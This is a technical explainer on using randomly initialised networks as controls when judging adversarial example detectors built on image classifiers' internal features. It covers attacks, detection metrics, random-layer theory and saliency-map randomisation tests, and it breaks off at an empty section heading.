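# Untrained-network controls for adversarial example detectors built on internal features

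## What feature-based detectors measure and what they are taken to show

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model give a wrong output. One defence is to leave the model unchanged and add a detector that flags suspicious inputs before anyone relies on the model's output. A feature-based detector computes its score from a neural network's internal activations (the numbers each layer produces) or from quantities derived from them. When such a detector performs well, researchers often take this as evidence about what the network has learned. An untrained control tests that inference by rebuilding the same detector on a network with the same architecture but random weights. Few published studies include this comparison, so some of the evidence comes from related tasks.

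### Adversarial examples and perturbation limits

The standard illustration is a photograph of a panda. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces it in three panels: the clean photograph, a noise-like perturbation, and an image with the perturbation added, which the network classifies as a gibbon although a person still sees a panda. The perturbation comes from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The attacker computes how the classification loss J would change with each pixel of the image x, given its correct label y, keeps only the sign of that change, and moves every pixel by a fixed amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

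x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual stronger attack. It takes many smaller steps of this kind and, after each one, pulls the image back inside the permitted distance from the original.

Papers often state that distance as a fraction such as 8/255. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software rescales it to between 0 and 1 before the network processes it. A limit of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker raise or lower every colour value in the image by at most eight steps, about 3 percent of the full range. This is an L∞ limit, because it bounds the largest single change. An L2 limit instead bounds the total length of the perturbation, so it allows larger changes to a few pixels.

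Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, attacked a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. Twenty steps of a PGD variant, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, cut its accuracy from 92.03 percent to 4.91 percent, below the 10 percent expected from random guessing.

### The detector pipeline

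Building a detector takes five steps: collecting clean and adversarial inputs, recording activations at chosen layers, fitting a readout that turns them into a score, setting a threshold, and testing on data not used in the earlier steps. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) give a clear early example in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*. They trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 to 91.3 percent accuracy and made an adversarial counterpart of every training image, which gave them a balanced set of clean and adversarial inputs. They then froze the network's weights, branched a small convolutional network off one of its layers, and trained that branch to output the probability that an input is adversarial.

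The best layer depended on the attack. For FGSM and its iterative versions, a middle layer worked best, where the features are already fairly abstract but the full spatial resolution remains. A later layer worked better for DeepFool, which searches for the nearest class boundary.

On test images, where chance was 50 percent, the detector's accuracy exceeded 80 percent for every attack that pushed the classifier below 30 percent accuracy, and 90 percent for those that pushed it below 10 percent. Metzen and colleagues also report that on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the detector stayed at chance against one iterative L2 attack. But a detector they trained on a larger version of the same attack recognised the smaller one with 78 percent accuracy, so the signal was present and the first detector's training had missed it. In a control experiment, a low score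 from any network, trained or random, can have the same cause.

A detector's threshold can be set with only clean data, which is convenient because nobody knows in advance what attacks a deployed detector will meet. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) gives an explicit rule. The user chooses a tolerable false alarm rate α, scores n clean calibration images, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 images and a 5 percent rate, that is the 95th score. In the paper's test, 5,000 calibration images and a nominal 5 percent rate gave 5.58 percent false alarms on 5,000 other images. The rule holds only while future clean inputs resemble the calibration set.

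Using separate data for each step of building a detector leaves less data for each one. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) divide their training set into four parts: 20 percent for finding activation patterns, 50 percent for training the detector, 15 percent for choosing between versions of it, and 15 percent for setting thresholds. They reserve the official test set for the final evaluation.

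All these scores also depend on what the attacker knows. When Metzen and colleagues attacked the classifier and the detector together, detection fell close to chance at some settings while the classifier stayed below 30 percent accuracy. Training the detector against such attacks brought detection back above 70 percent. The detector of Yun and colleagues still has this weakness. Under a comparable attack at 8/255, with the threshold set at 5 percent false alarms, it missed wrong answers on more than three quarters of the images that the classifier had originally got right.

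### AUROC and detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random clean one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Suppose four clean images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four adversarial images score 0.25, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The adversarial image scores higher in 2 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 13 of the 16 possible pairs of one adversarial and one clean image, so the AUROC is 13/16, or about 0.81.

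However, an operator has to pick one threshold, so the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate is more informative for them. The false alarm rate is the share of clean inputs that the detector flags, and the detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags. If the operator of the toy detector accepts flagging one in four clean images, a threshold of 0.3 catches three of the four adversarial images, a detection rate of 75 percent. If the operator accepts no false alarms, the threshold must rise to 0.6, and the detection rate drops to 50 percent.

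AUROC and the detection rate at a low false-alarm rate can differ widely, because AUROC's average includes thresholds that nobody would use. The detector in *Learning to Verify* is a second network that checks the classifier's answer, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far evaluated it against attacks aimed at both networks. On CIFAR-10 with PGD, its AUROC was 0.79, but it caught only 21.5 percent of adversarial images at 1 percent false alarms and 38.8 percent at 5 percent. Against an L2 attack, its AUROC was 0.65, above the 0.5 expected by chance, but at 5 percent false alarms it caught 2.7 percent of adversarial images, fewer than the 5 percent expected from flagging images at random.

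Papers also differ in which adversarial inputs they count. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a review by Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), defines the detection rate over only the attacks that fooled the model. In their basic experiments, Metzen and colleagues counted every perturbed test image, whether or not it fooled the classifier. Scores from different papers are therefore seldom directly comparable.

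### Three families of detector

Detectors in the first family are classifiers trained on activations to distinguish clean from adversarial examples. Metzen and colleagues' branch network is an early example. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a recent one, which compresses features from several stages of an image classifier into a few vectors, combines them in a small graph network, and outputs a single score. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's motivation is the practical problem that a detector built on one network's features tends to fail when that network is replaced.

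Another family measures how far an input lies from clean data in feature space, or how thinly clean data populate the region around it. Aldahdooh and colleagues list the older scores of this type:

- kernel density, which estimates how crowded the neighbourhood of the input's activation vector is;
- local intrinsic dimensionality, which looks at how the distances to its neighbours are distributed;
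- Mahalanobis distance, which measures the distance to a class average in units of the features' own spread;
- nearest-neighbour scores, which compare the input with the training examples closest to it.

The 2025 detector of Sun and colleagues is one of the simplest in this family. It stores the average activation direction of each class at each layer, computes the cosine similarity between a new image and every class across the layers, and flags the image if even its best match is poor. It caught 80.28 percent of the adversarial images in the CIFAR-10 experiment described above, although Sun and colleagues used adversarial images to choose the threshold.

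Other recent detectors have trained parts, but train them only on clean data. Yun and colleagues train small networks to reconstruct earlier layers from the last one. Clean images give similar reconstruction errors across layers, while several attacks produce much larger errors in one or a few layers. The detection score rises as the errors grow and as they become concentrated in fewer layers. Against PGD on CIFAR-10, this detector reached an AUROC of 0.97. Local intrinsic dimensionality reached 0.61 when tested on attacks absent from its training, and a nearest-neighbour detector reached 0.51. In *Pulling Back the Curtain*, Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (2025) attach small networks to the frozen layers of a classifier and train them to gather each class into a tight cluster, so that an adversarial image shows up as a shift away from the cluster centres.

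The newest family of methods counts active latents in a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of many directions, called latents, most of which are inactive on any given input. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, counted active latents in an image classifier. At the last stage, they found an average of 126 for clean images, 351 for PGD images and 128 for FGSM images, so the effect depends heavily on the attack. They were studying why adversarial examples exist and did not build a detector. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) presents SAEgis, a detector for models that process images and text together. It selects the 256 latents whose activity rises most under attack and flags an image when unusually many of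 them are active.

### Three claims behind one score

People use a high score from any of these detectors to support three claims of increasing strength. The separability claim is that the detector can tell adversarial inputs from clean ones for the attack, perturbation limit and data tested. The learned-feature claim is that features the network learned in training reveal the attack. The attacked-model claim is that the attacked network's own features reveal it, and that another trained network's features would do so less well or not at all.

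Researchers move easily from one of these claims to the next. The SAEgis paper reports that "learned sparse latent features naturally capture attack-relevant signals", which is a learned-feature claim. Gorton and Lewis attribute their counts to trained networks packing more features into a layer than it has dimensions, which lets an attacker exploit the interference between them. Metzen and colleagues suggest more tentatively that a detector may pick up inputs that have moved away from natural images towards a nearby class boundary. Their explanation leans towards the attacked-model claim because that boundary belongs to the classifier under attack.

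Any of these explanations may be right, but a detection score on its own cannot establish them. The score is s(x) = r(φ(x)), where φ is the network up to the chosen layers and r is the readout. AUROC depends only on how s is distributed over clean and adversarial inputs. Because φ is a fixed function of the pixels, the activations contain no information about the perturbation that the pixels lack. At most, φ can arrange that information so that a simple readout can use it. A high AUROC therefore shows that the two sets of inputs differ and that φ preserved enough of the difference for r to detect it. It does not show whether φ had to be trained or had to be the attacked model. That depends on what the score would have been with a different network in place of φ, and even random layers preserve much of the information in the pixels.

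The usual baselines don't show whether training supplied the signal. The SAEgis experiments compare SAEgis with a detector that works on the model's ordinary activations and another that uses its attention maps. Both take their features from the same trained model as SAEgis, so the comparison only ranks ways of using that model's features.

There is already some reason to doubt the attacked-model claim. Yun and colleagues compare their method with BEYOND, a 2024 detector that takes its features from a separate pretrained network and compares an image with altered copies of itself. BEYOND's AUROC against PGD on CIFAR-10 was 0.99, slightly higher than that of their own reconstruction score. The two methods differ in more than the network, so this comparison doesn't isolate the network's effect. A test that did would run the same detector on an independently trained network with the same architecture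 and training data but a different random initialization.

The untrained control for the learned-feature claim replaces φ with a randomly weighted network of the same architecture and keeps the same inputs, layers and procedure for fitting the readout. A high score from the trained network is not evidence for learned features if the control scores as well. If the trained network scores clearly higher than several such controls, the difference is evidence that training contributed to the signal.

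## Why an untrained network can separate adversarial from clean inputs

An untrained network can support a good detector because the attack changes the pixels, and random layers pass much of that change on to the readout. How much they pass on depends on their width and depth and on how they treat negative values. Some signals of an attack should be weak or absent in random features, and a trained network is most likely to have an advantage in detecting those signals.

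### What a network can add

The features φ(x) are a fixed function of the pixels x, so they contain no information about an attack that the pixels lack. The best possible detector on the pixels therefore does at least as well as the best possible detector on any network's features, whether the network is trained or random.

In information theory this is the data-processing inequality. Let T record whether someone perturbed the input X. Then

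I(T; φ(X)) ≤ I(T; X)

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The two sides are equal if φ is injective, meaning that different inputs always give different features, because the features then determine the pixels.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) made this argument about language models in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. Researchers often train a classifier to read a grammatical property, such as part of speech, from a model's activations, and take its success as a sign of what the model has learned. Pimentel and colleagues showed that, under a mild assumption, the activations of the language model BERT hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. The two can still differ in "ease of extraction", but the paper offers no way to measure it.

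They estimated how much more BERT's activations reveal about parts of speech than word vectors that ignore context. In theory the difference cannot be negative, but their estimate was negative in six of eleven languages. They attribute this to limited training data, which made the information in BERT's activations harder to extract. The readout of an adversarial-example detector also learns from limited data, so a network can make the readout more or less accurate without changing the information available.

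The attacked model's weights are the same for every input, so knowing them is not enough to tell whether a particular input is adversarial, even though the attacker computed the perturbation from them. The weights are useful because a detector can use them to find the directions attackers tend to choose. A detector without them has to learn those directions from examples.

There is evidence that the pixels of real adversarial images often contain a usable trace, although none of the above guarantees it. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, used a statistical test on the raw inputs to distinguish batches of about 50 adversarial inputs from clean data.

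### Quadratic detectors on a random linear layer

For one kind of layer and one kind of detector, it is possible to prove that random weights cost nothing. A quadratic detector scores an input by a weighted sum of its values, their squares and their pairwise products:

q(x) = xᵀAx + cᵀx + d

The energy of an image in some band of frequencies has this form, and so does the Mahalanobis distance to a fixed average.

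Take a linear layer h = Wx + b with n inputs and m outputs, and suppose it is injective. Then W has full column rank, so the matrix V = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ exists and VW is the identity. Multiplying h − b by V gives back the input, x = V(h − b). Substituting this into q gives

q(x) = (h − b)ᵀVᵀAV(h − b) + cᵀV(h − b) + d

which is a quadratic function of h. It gives every input the same score as before, so its AUROC is the same too. Conversely, every quadratic function of h is a quadratic function of x. The best quadratic detector on the layer's outputs is therefore exactly as good as the best one on the pixels.

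A linear layer with n inputs, m outputs and independent Gaussian weights is injective with probability one whenever m ≥ n. If the trained layer is also injective, the two layers support the same quadratic detectors. For the Mahalanobis distance, if the detector estimates the mean and full covariance matrix from the layer's outputs (using a pseudo-inverse where m > n), the weight matrix W cancels and the distance equals the one computed on pixels.

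The proof shows that an equally good detector exists, but not that a fitting procedure will find it. A colour image from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values, so a general quadratic detector on its pixels has about 4.7 million coefficients for squares and products alone. In practice people restrict or penalise the coefficients, and then the choice of W matters. A square Gaussian matrix shrinks some directions almost to nothing, and a penalised readout may ignore a signal that lies in them. If W has four times as many outputs as inputs, it stretches no direction more than about three times as much as any other, and the problem largely disappears.

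**Narrow layers.** If a layer has fewer outputs (m) than inputs (n), it sends at least n − m directions to zero and removes any part of the perturbation that lies in them. Deep image classifiers end with far fewer features than inputs. In ResNet-18, a common classifier, the last feature layer has 512 values, while a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. No such layer can keep everything, whatever its weights, but it may still keep enough, because images do not fill the whole space of possible pixel values. Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015) proved in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* that one can approximately recover the input of a random layer from its output, with an error that depends on the effective size of the data set and not directly on the number of pixels. For detection, though, the data set has to include adversarial images too. A perturbation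 made of fine noise can take an image outside the small set that clean images occupy, and a guarantee for clean images alone does not cover such an image.

Most image classifiers follow each linear layer with a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. In a random layer, this sets about half the outputs to zero for any given input. To remain injective, the layer needs at least as many nonzero outputs as input values for every possible input. Xie (2026) proved in *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer* that large layers with independent Gaussian weights have a sharp threshold for injectivity, between 4 and 7 outputs per input value. Numerical estimates put it near 6.698. A convolutional layer with 64 filters that keeps the full resolution of a colour image has about 21 outputs per input value, but the theorem does not cover it because its weights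 are shared across positions.

Above the threshold, the outputs retain all the information in the input, but the quadratic proof does not apply directly because different inputs activate different outputs. It does apply if every weight vector w is paired with its opposite −w. Then ReLU(w·x) − ReLU(−w·x) = w·x, so subtracting the paired outputs recovers the linear layer. This design needs only 2n outputs.

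### Worked example: extra energy in fine detail

We can use a simple model to show how large the trace in the pixels can be. Natural images vary much less in fine detail than in coarse structure. Suppose clean inputs vary independently along k high-frequency directions, with a Gaussian distribution of mean zero and variance s² in each. The attack adds +ε or −ε at random in each direction.

Positive and negative changes are equally likely, so every weighted sum of the values stays symmetric around zero and has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, no better than chance. Squaring the values removes their signs, so let E be the sum of the k squared values.

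- On clean inputs, E has mean ks² and variance 2ks⁴.
- On adversarial inputs, E has mean k(s² + ε²) and variance k(2s⁴ + 4ε²s²).

The difference in E between a random adversarial input and a random clean one has mean kε² and variance 4ks⁴ + 4kε²s², and the AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive. For large k the difference is approximately Gaussian, so

AUROC ≈ Φ(kε² / √(4ks⁴ + 4kε²s²))

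where Φ here stands for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With k = 1,000 and ε/s = 0.5, the argument is 3.54 and the AUROC is above 0.999. In a single direction the same attack gives an AUROC of only 0.54, so nearly all of the detector's power comes from adding up many weak clues. With ε/s = 0.2 the argument falls to 0.62 and the AUROC to about 0.73. To reach 0.99 takes about 430 directions at the larger ratio and about 14,000 at the smaller, more than four times the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image.

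This calculation does not use a classifier. E is a quadratic function of the pixels, so a quadratic readout can compute it from the output of any injective linear layer, trained or untrained. The gap between the trained and untrained scores is then zero, however high both scores are.

The detector still has to measure the right directions. Suppose the inputs also have just ten coarse directions in which clean images vary with a standard deviation of 10s and the attack has no component. If the detector sums the squares over all directions, its AUROC at ε/s = 0.5 drops from above 0.999 to about 0.66, because ordinary differences between images are now larger than the extra energy from the attack. The total squared activation of a random layer has the same weakness because it roughly tracks the energy of the whole image. A readout fitted to data can avoid the problem by learning to give the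 coarse directions less weight.

A narrow layer has fewer output directions free of coarse content. Suppose coarse content fills L dimensions and a random linear layer has m outputs, where L < m ≤ L + k. The readout can discard the L output directions that coarse content reaches, which leaves m − L directions, so m − L replaces k in the formula. If m − L is 100, the AUROC at ε/s = 0.5 is about 0.87. If m ≤ L, coarse content reaches every output direction.

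ReLU can make this signal easier to detect. If each of the 1,000 fine-detail values passes through a ReLU, the attack raises the average output by about 12 percent, because larger swings have larger positive parts. The sum of the outputs then has an AUROC of about 0.96, compared with 0.5 for the sum of the values before ReLU. So a linear readout on random ReLU features can pick up a change that no linear detector on the pixels would detect. This improvement comes from the activation function and does not depend on training.

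The model assumes independent directions of equal variance, which makes detection easier than it is in practice. Real images also vary in how much fine detail they contain, so a sharp photograph of grass can have more energy than an attacked photograph of the sky.

### How small perturbations pass through many random layers

Detectors often use features from deep layers, so it also matters whether a perturbation fades before it reaches them. For wide random ReLU layers, the angle between two inputs changes according to an exact rule, which follows from the arc-cosine kernel. Cho and Saul introduced this kernel, a formula for the similarity of two inputs after a random layer, in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning* (2009).

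The calculation assumes fully connected layers with ReLU, no bias terms, and independent Gaussian weights with mean zero. It also assumes He initialisation, a standard way to choose starting weights, which sets their variance to 2/n for a layer with n inputs. Finally, it lets the number of outputs m grow without limit, so that averages over outputs settle at their expected values. For inputs x and y with an angle θ between them and outputs h(x) and h(y), the kernel gives

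h(x)·h(y) / m → ‖x‖‖y‖ [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / (πn)

Setting y = x shows that the average squared activation stays the same from one layer to the next. Dividing by the lengths of the two outputs gives their new angle θ′:

cos θ′ = cos θ + (sin θ − θ cos θ) / π

For a small angle, cos θ is about 1 − θ²/2 and sin θ − θ cos θ is about θ³/3. Hence θ′² ≈ θ²(1 − 2θ/3π), and taking the square root,

θ′ ≈ θ(1 − θ/3π)

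Each layer shrinks the angle by a fraction proportional to the angle itself, so small angles shrink very little. After L layers, a small initial angle θ becomes about θ/(1 + Lθ/3π).

As an example, take images with the mean subtracted and a root mean square value of 0.25. A perturbation that changes every colour value by 8/255, at right angles to the image, turns it by about 0.125 radians, or 7.2 degrees. Compare that with two unrelated images that start at right angles to each other:

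| Random layers passed | Angle between unrelated images | Angle between an image and its attacked copy | Second angle as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0° | 7.2° | 8% |
| 1 | 71.4° | 7.1° | 10% |
| 3 | 52.8° | 6.9° | 13% |
| 5 | 42.6° | 6.7° | 16% |
| 10 | 29.4° | 6.3° | 22% |

After ten layers, the angle between a clean image and its perturbed copy is still 88 percent of its original size, while the angle between unrelated images has shrunk to 33 percent. The angle caused by the perturbation would take about 75 layers to halve. The perturbation must survive to be detected, but a detector receives one image at a time, without the clean copy for comparison, so the perturbation must also shift features in a way that clean images rarely do.

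Distances behave in the same way. Cho and Saul (2011), in *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification*, showed that a very small displacement of the input keeps its full length in the feature space of this kernel. Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein instead claimed that random ReLU layers shrink distances most where the angle is smallest, which would make small perturbations vanish first. Gulcu and Güngör (2019), in *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"*, traced this claim to a sign error in the distance theorem. Under the corrected formula, distances shrink more at larger angles. The earlier paper's separate theorem about angles is correct and agrees with the rule above.

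Real layers have finite width, so the angle between two inputs depends more on chance than it would in the infinite-width limit. Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, found that for small angles each layer of width n lowers the expected value of ln sin²θ by about a further 2/n and adds a variance of about 8/n. They checked their formulas on 5,000 random networks of width 256, starting from an angle of 0.1 radians. Over 30 layers of that width, the extra shrinkage is only about 11 percent, but the accumulated variance is large enough that a typical network might leave the angle 40 percent smaller or 60 percent larger than the central value. One random network is therefore a poor guide to how random networks generally affect a given perturbation.

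**Convolutional layers.** A convolutional filter processes one small patch at a time, so the rule for angles applies to each patch separately. In *A Johnson–Lindenstrauss Framework for Randomly Initialized CNNs*, Nachum, Hazła and colleagues (2021) passed pairs of images from Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet through a single random convolutional layer with ReLU. The similarity of the two images hardly changed, with a fitted slope of about 0.97. They attribute this to the nearly uniform colour of most patches in natural images. Pairs of random Gaussian inputs instead followed the rule for fully connected layers.

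So convolutional networks pull unrelated photographs together more slowly than the table suggests, although this contraction builds up with depth and is stronger when the mean is subtracted from the images. Nachum and colleagues also prove a limit on the contraction, which implies that one random convolutional layer preserves, on average, at least about 71 percent of a small angle. The angle shrinks most when the perturbation is small compared with the whole image but large compared with the patches it falls on.

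Batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations using averages over a batch of inputs, reverses the trend. Nachum and colleagues report that it moves the images' activations apart until they are at right angles in deep layers. Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, so for them the table is only a guide to the mechanism.

### Signals that need learned features

Random weights carry the perturbation forward but have no connection to the classes. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) proves that rotating the input of a random fully connected network with Gaussian weights does not change the distribution of its outputs over draws of the weights. The distribution of the network's outputs on an image and its perturbed copy therefore depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them. On average, a perturbation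 that pushes a panda towards "gibbon" has the same effect as a random one of the same length and at the same angle to the image. In the energy example, the preference for fine detail came entirely from the readout, which was trained on clean images and learned where their variance is low.

The symmetry is weaker for convolutional networks. It covers only rotations applied identically to the values at every position, which for a photograph means rotating every pixel's colour in the same way. The spatial arrangement of the pixels still matters because convolutions combine neighbouring pixels. A random convolutional network can therefore respond differently to fine noise and to smooth changes, but its weights don't systematically favour the direction of any class.

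The clearest candidate for a learned signal is a mismatch between an image's activations and the class it shows. In a trained classifier, a successful attack on an image of a panda may make its late activations resemble those of gibbons, even though the picture still looks like a panda. Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina (2020), in *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, used this mismatch to build a detector. They averaged the activations of each class in a trained network to obtain a prototype, then projected a new image's activations and all the prototypes into many random subspaces. The nearest prototype should be the same class in nearly every subspace for a clean image, but should vary more for an adversarial image, which has been pulled away from its true class and towards a wrong one. The detector's AUROC ranged from 0.92 to 0.98 on CIFAR-10, street-number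 photographs and a small version of ImageNet. Only the projections are random in this method, since the activations come from trained networks.

The same detector should do much worse on an untrained network. A class prototype there summarises little more than the pixel-level similarities among the images of a class, and an attack within 8/255 moves the features a few degrees, but not specifically toward any prototype. Giryes and colleagues describe random networks as "blind to the data labels".

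A second candidate is a sudden change between layers. Yun and colleagues' detector, described in the previous section, relies on attacks disturbing some layers of a trained network far more than others. In a wide random network, the angle in the table shrinks by only about one percent per layer, so such a detector should have little to detect. Scores based on the classifier's confidence should also fail, because an untrained network's answers are not meaningful. These predictions come from the theory of random networks, and an untrained control can test them.

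A small perturbation can have a large effect on a random network. Daniely proves that random convolutional networks have adversarial examples when the input has many values at each position, so the result has little bearing on photographs, which have three colour values per pixel. In a fully connected network, whose whole input counts as one position with d values, a perturbation of roughly 1/√d of the input's length is typically enough to change the sign of a single output. This is because the output responds to only one direction at a time, and an image usually has only a small part of its length in any one direction. However, the attacker has to choose the perturbation for that particular random network, whereas the adversarial examples in a detection experiment are chosen for the attacked model.

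An untrained network's performance on class-related signals also depends on the readout. The adversarial image still shows the panda and contains the perturbation that makes the attacked model output "gibbon". With enough labelled examples, a large enough readout could learn to recognise both from random features, in effect by training a new classifier on top of them. A simple readout, such as a linear classifier or a distance to class prototypes, cannot do this, so a trained network's advantage on these signals should be largest when the readout is simple.

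## Choosing the control networks

An untrained network is one of several kinds of control network that can replace the attacked model inside a detector. Each kind removes different parts of what training produced, so each tests a different explanation of a high detection score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this point about interpretability methods in general, and argues that researchers should report which randomised network they chose and why.

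The table lists six controls, starting with the one that keeps least of the attacked model. For each control, the experimenter uses the same layers, the same clean images and the same adversarial images, which were made for the attacked model, but refits the readout. Refitting is necessary because the order of units in a layer is arbitrary. Unit 17 in one network has no particular relation to unit 17 in another, so a readout fitted to the first network would fail on the second for that reason alone.

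| Control network | What it keeps | What it removes | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh initialisation | Architecture | Everything learned | Whether training contributes to the score |
| Trained weights shuffled within each layer | Architecture and each layer's set of weight values | The arrangement of the weights | Whether the size and spread of trained weights are enough |
| Some layers randomised | Trained weights in the other layers | Learned weights in the chosen layers | Which layers the signal depends on |
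| Training on random labels | Architecture, training images and training procedure | The link between images and classes | Whether the useful features depend on the classes |
| Independently trained network | Architecture, images, labels and procedure | The attacked model's particular weights | Whether the signal is specific to the attacked model |
| Trained network with hidden units permuted | The complete function | The order of the units | Whether the code works correctly |

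### Randomisation tests for saliency maps

The design comes from research on saliency maps, images that mark the pixels most important to a network's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They made maps with a trained network, randomised its weights, made new maps of the same images, and measured how similar the two sets were. If a map hardly changes when the weights are randomised, it cannot explain anything the network learned.

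"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised the weights of trained networks in three ways. It re-initialised the whole network, randomised single layers while leaving the others trained, and randomised layers cumulatively from the output to the input, in a cascade. The cascade took 17 steps for Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet. In a separate test, the paper compared saliency maps from a normally trained network with those from a new network trained on shuffled labels.

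The plain gradient, which measures how the class score would change with each pixel, passed these tests. GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to highlight regions of the image, also passed. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative signals at every ReLU, failed because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation maps by GradCAM maps, failed too. Maps from integrated gradients and from the product of gradient and input still looked like the originals, but the signs of their values no longer matched once the top layers were random.

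Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to an edge detector, which produces similar pictures without any trained model. They showed how a random network can also act like an edge detector. In a single random convolutional layer, the same ReLUs are active throughout a uniform region, and the pattern changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map. An untrained network can support an adversarial example detector for much the same reason.

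A saliency map that ignores the weights is useless for explaining a model, but a detector that works equally well on random features still works as a detector. Failing the control refutes only the claim that the detector relies on learned features.

### Fresh and shuffled weights

Fresh initialisation redraws every weight from the distribution used before training. This is the strict form of the untrained control, and it directly tests the learned-feature claim. It keeps the architecture, which still shapes the features through convolutions that compare neighbouring pixels, pooling that averages over regions, and skip connections that carry early signals to late layers. Adebayo and colleagues note that randomly initialised networks can provide useful representations. A high score from this control therefore shows that training was unnecessary, but testing whether the network itself was necessary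 requires an input-only baseline.

Comparison with chance can be misleading. In one experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, every layer of the language model BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomly re-initialised copies.

Training also changes the size and spread of the weights, so a trained network may differ from a freshly initialised one in ways largely unrelated to what its filters detect. For example, a few very large weights can make some units dominate a layer. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer keeps their values but destroys their arrangement. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, treats re-initialising and shuffling as two versions of the same test. For a detector, it is better to treat them as separate tests, because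 if the shuffled network scores well and the freshly initialised one does not, the trained network's advantage may come from the distribution of its weights.

Some evidence suggests that the distribution of weights alone carries little of what a classifier learns. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) reports an experiment on pruned versions of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, using weights from 500 or 2,000 steps into training. Networks that continued training from these weights did better than networks that started from the original initialisation, but they did no better if the weights were first shuffled within layers. However, the experiment measured classification and used weights from early in training, so a detector could behave differently.

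The control also depends on whether the experimenter shuffles weights within each filter or across the whole layer. Suppose a first-layer filter has learned to detect horizontal edges in a greyscale image, with weights of 1 in its top row, 0 in its middle row and −1 in its bottom row. The nine weights sum to zero, so the filter gives no response to a uniform patch. Shuffling the weights within the filter destroys the edge detector but leaves the sum at zero, so the filter still gives no response to uniform patches and still responds to fine detail, where the trace of an attack is often easiest to find. If the experimenter shuffles weights across all the filters in the layer, most filters no longer sum to zero. Shuffling across the whole layer is therefore the stricter control, and comparing the two can show whether the learned zero sum explains the detector's score.

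### Randomising some of the layers

Partial randomisation can show where a signal comes from, but the result depends on the order in which layers are randomised. Activations at a given layer depend only on that layer and those before it. Suppose a detector reads layer 8 of a 20-layer classifier. A cascade that starts at the output and randomises layers 20 to 9 cannot change the detector's score. Even after layer 8 is randomised, the features the detector reads have still passed through seven trained layers. The network becomes an untrained control only when the cascade reaches the input. A score that stays high for most of the cascade is therefore not evidence that the detector ignores learned features.

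Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, identified a related problem with saliency maps. They kept the early layers of VGG-16, an image classifier, and randomised everything after layer 12. The new maps retained much of the structure of the originals, because the trained layers had already determined which parts of the image produced strong activations, and random layers tend to preserve such differences. A theorem in the paper shows that when two equal-sized groups of units feed into the same random unit, and one group is at least ten times as active as the other, the weaker group has at most about a 3 percent chance of making the larger positive contribution.

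When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the end of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores, because most of the signal bypassed the random layer through skip connections. In a network with skip connections, a detector's score may also hardly change when any one layer is randomised, even if the detector depends heavily on learned features.

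Randomizing the layers from the input onward avoids some of these problems. Binder and colleagues suggest that this order could behave differently because it removes the strongly activated features at their source. It also changes a detector's features from the first step. But the remaining trained layers receive inputs unlike those they were trained on, so a drop in the score can come from this mismatch as well as from the loss of useful features. The two orders can also have the same effect. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports that, for a method that explains distances between a network's representations, the structure of the maps disappeared in both orders as soon as one layer was random.

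Partly random networks are most useful after a fully untrained control has shown a clear gap in detection performance between the trained and untrained networks. A detector that reads layer 8 can then be rebuilt on networks with layers 1 to 2, 1 to 4, 1 to 6 and 1 to 8 random. A sharp fall in performance at one step suggests which layers to study next, although the mismatch between random and trained layers may also cause the fall.

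### Training on random labels

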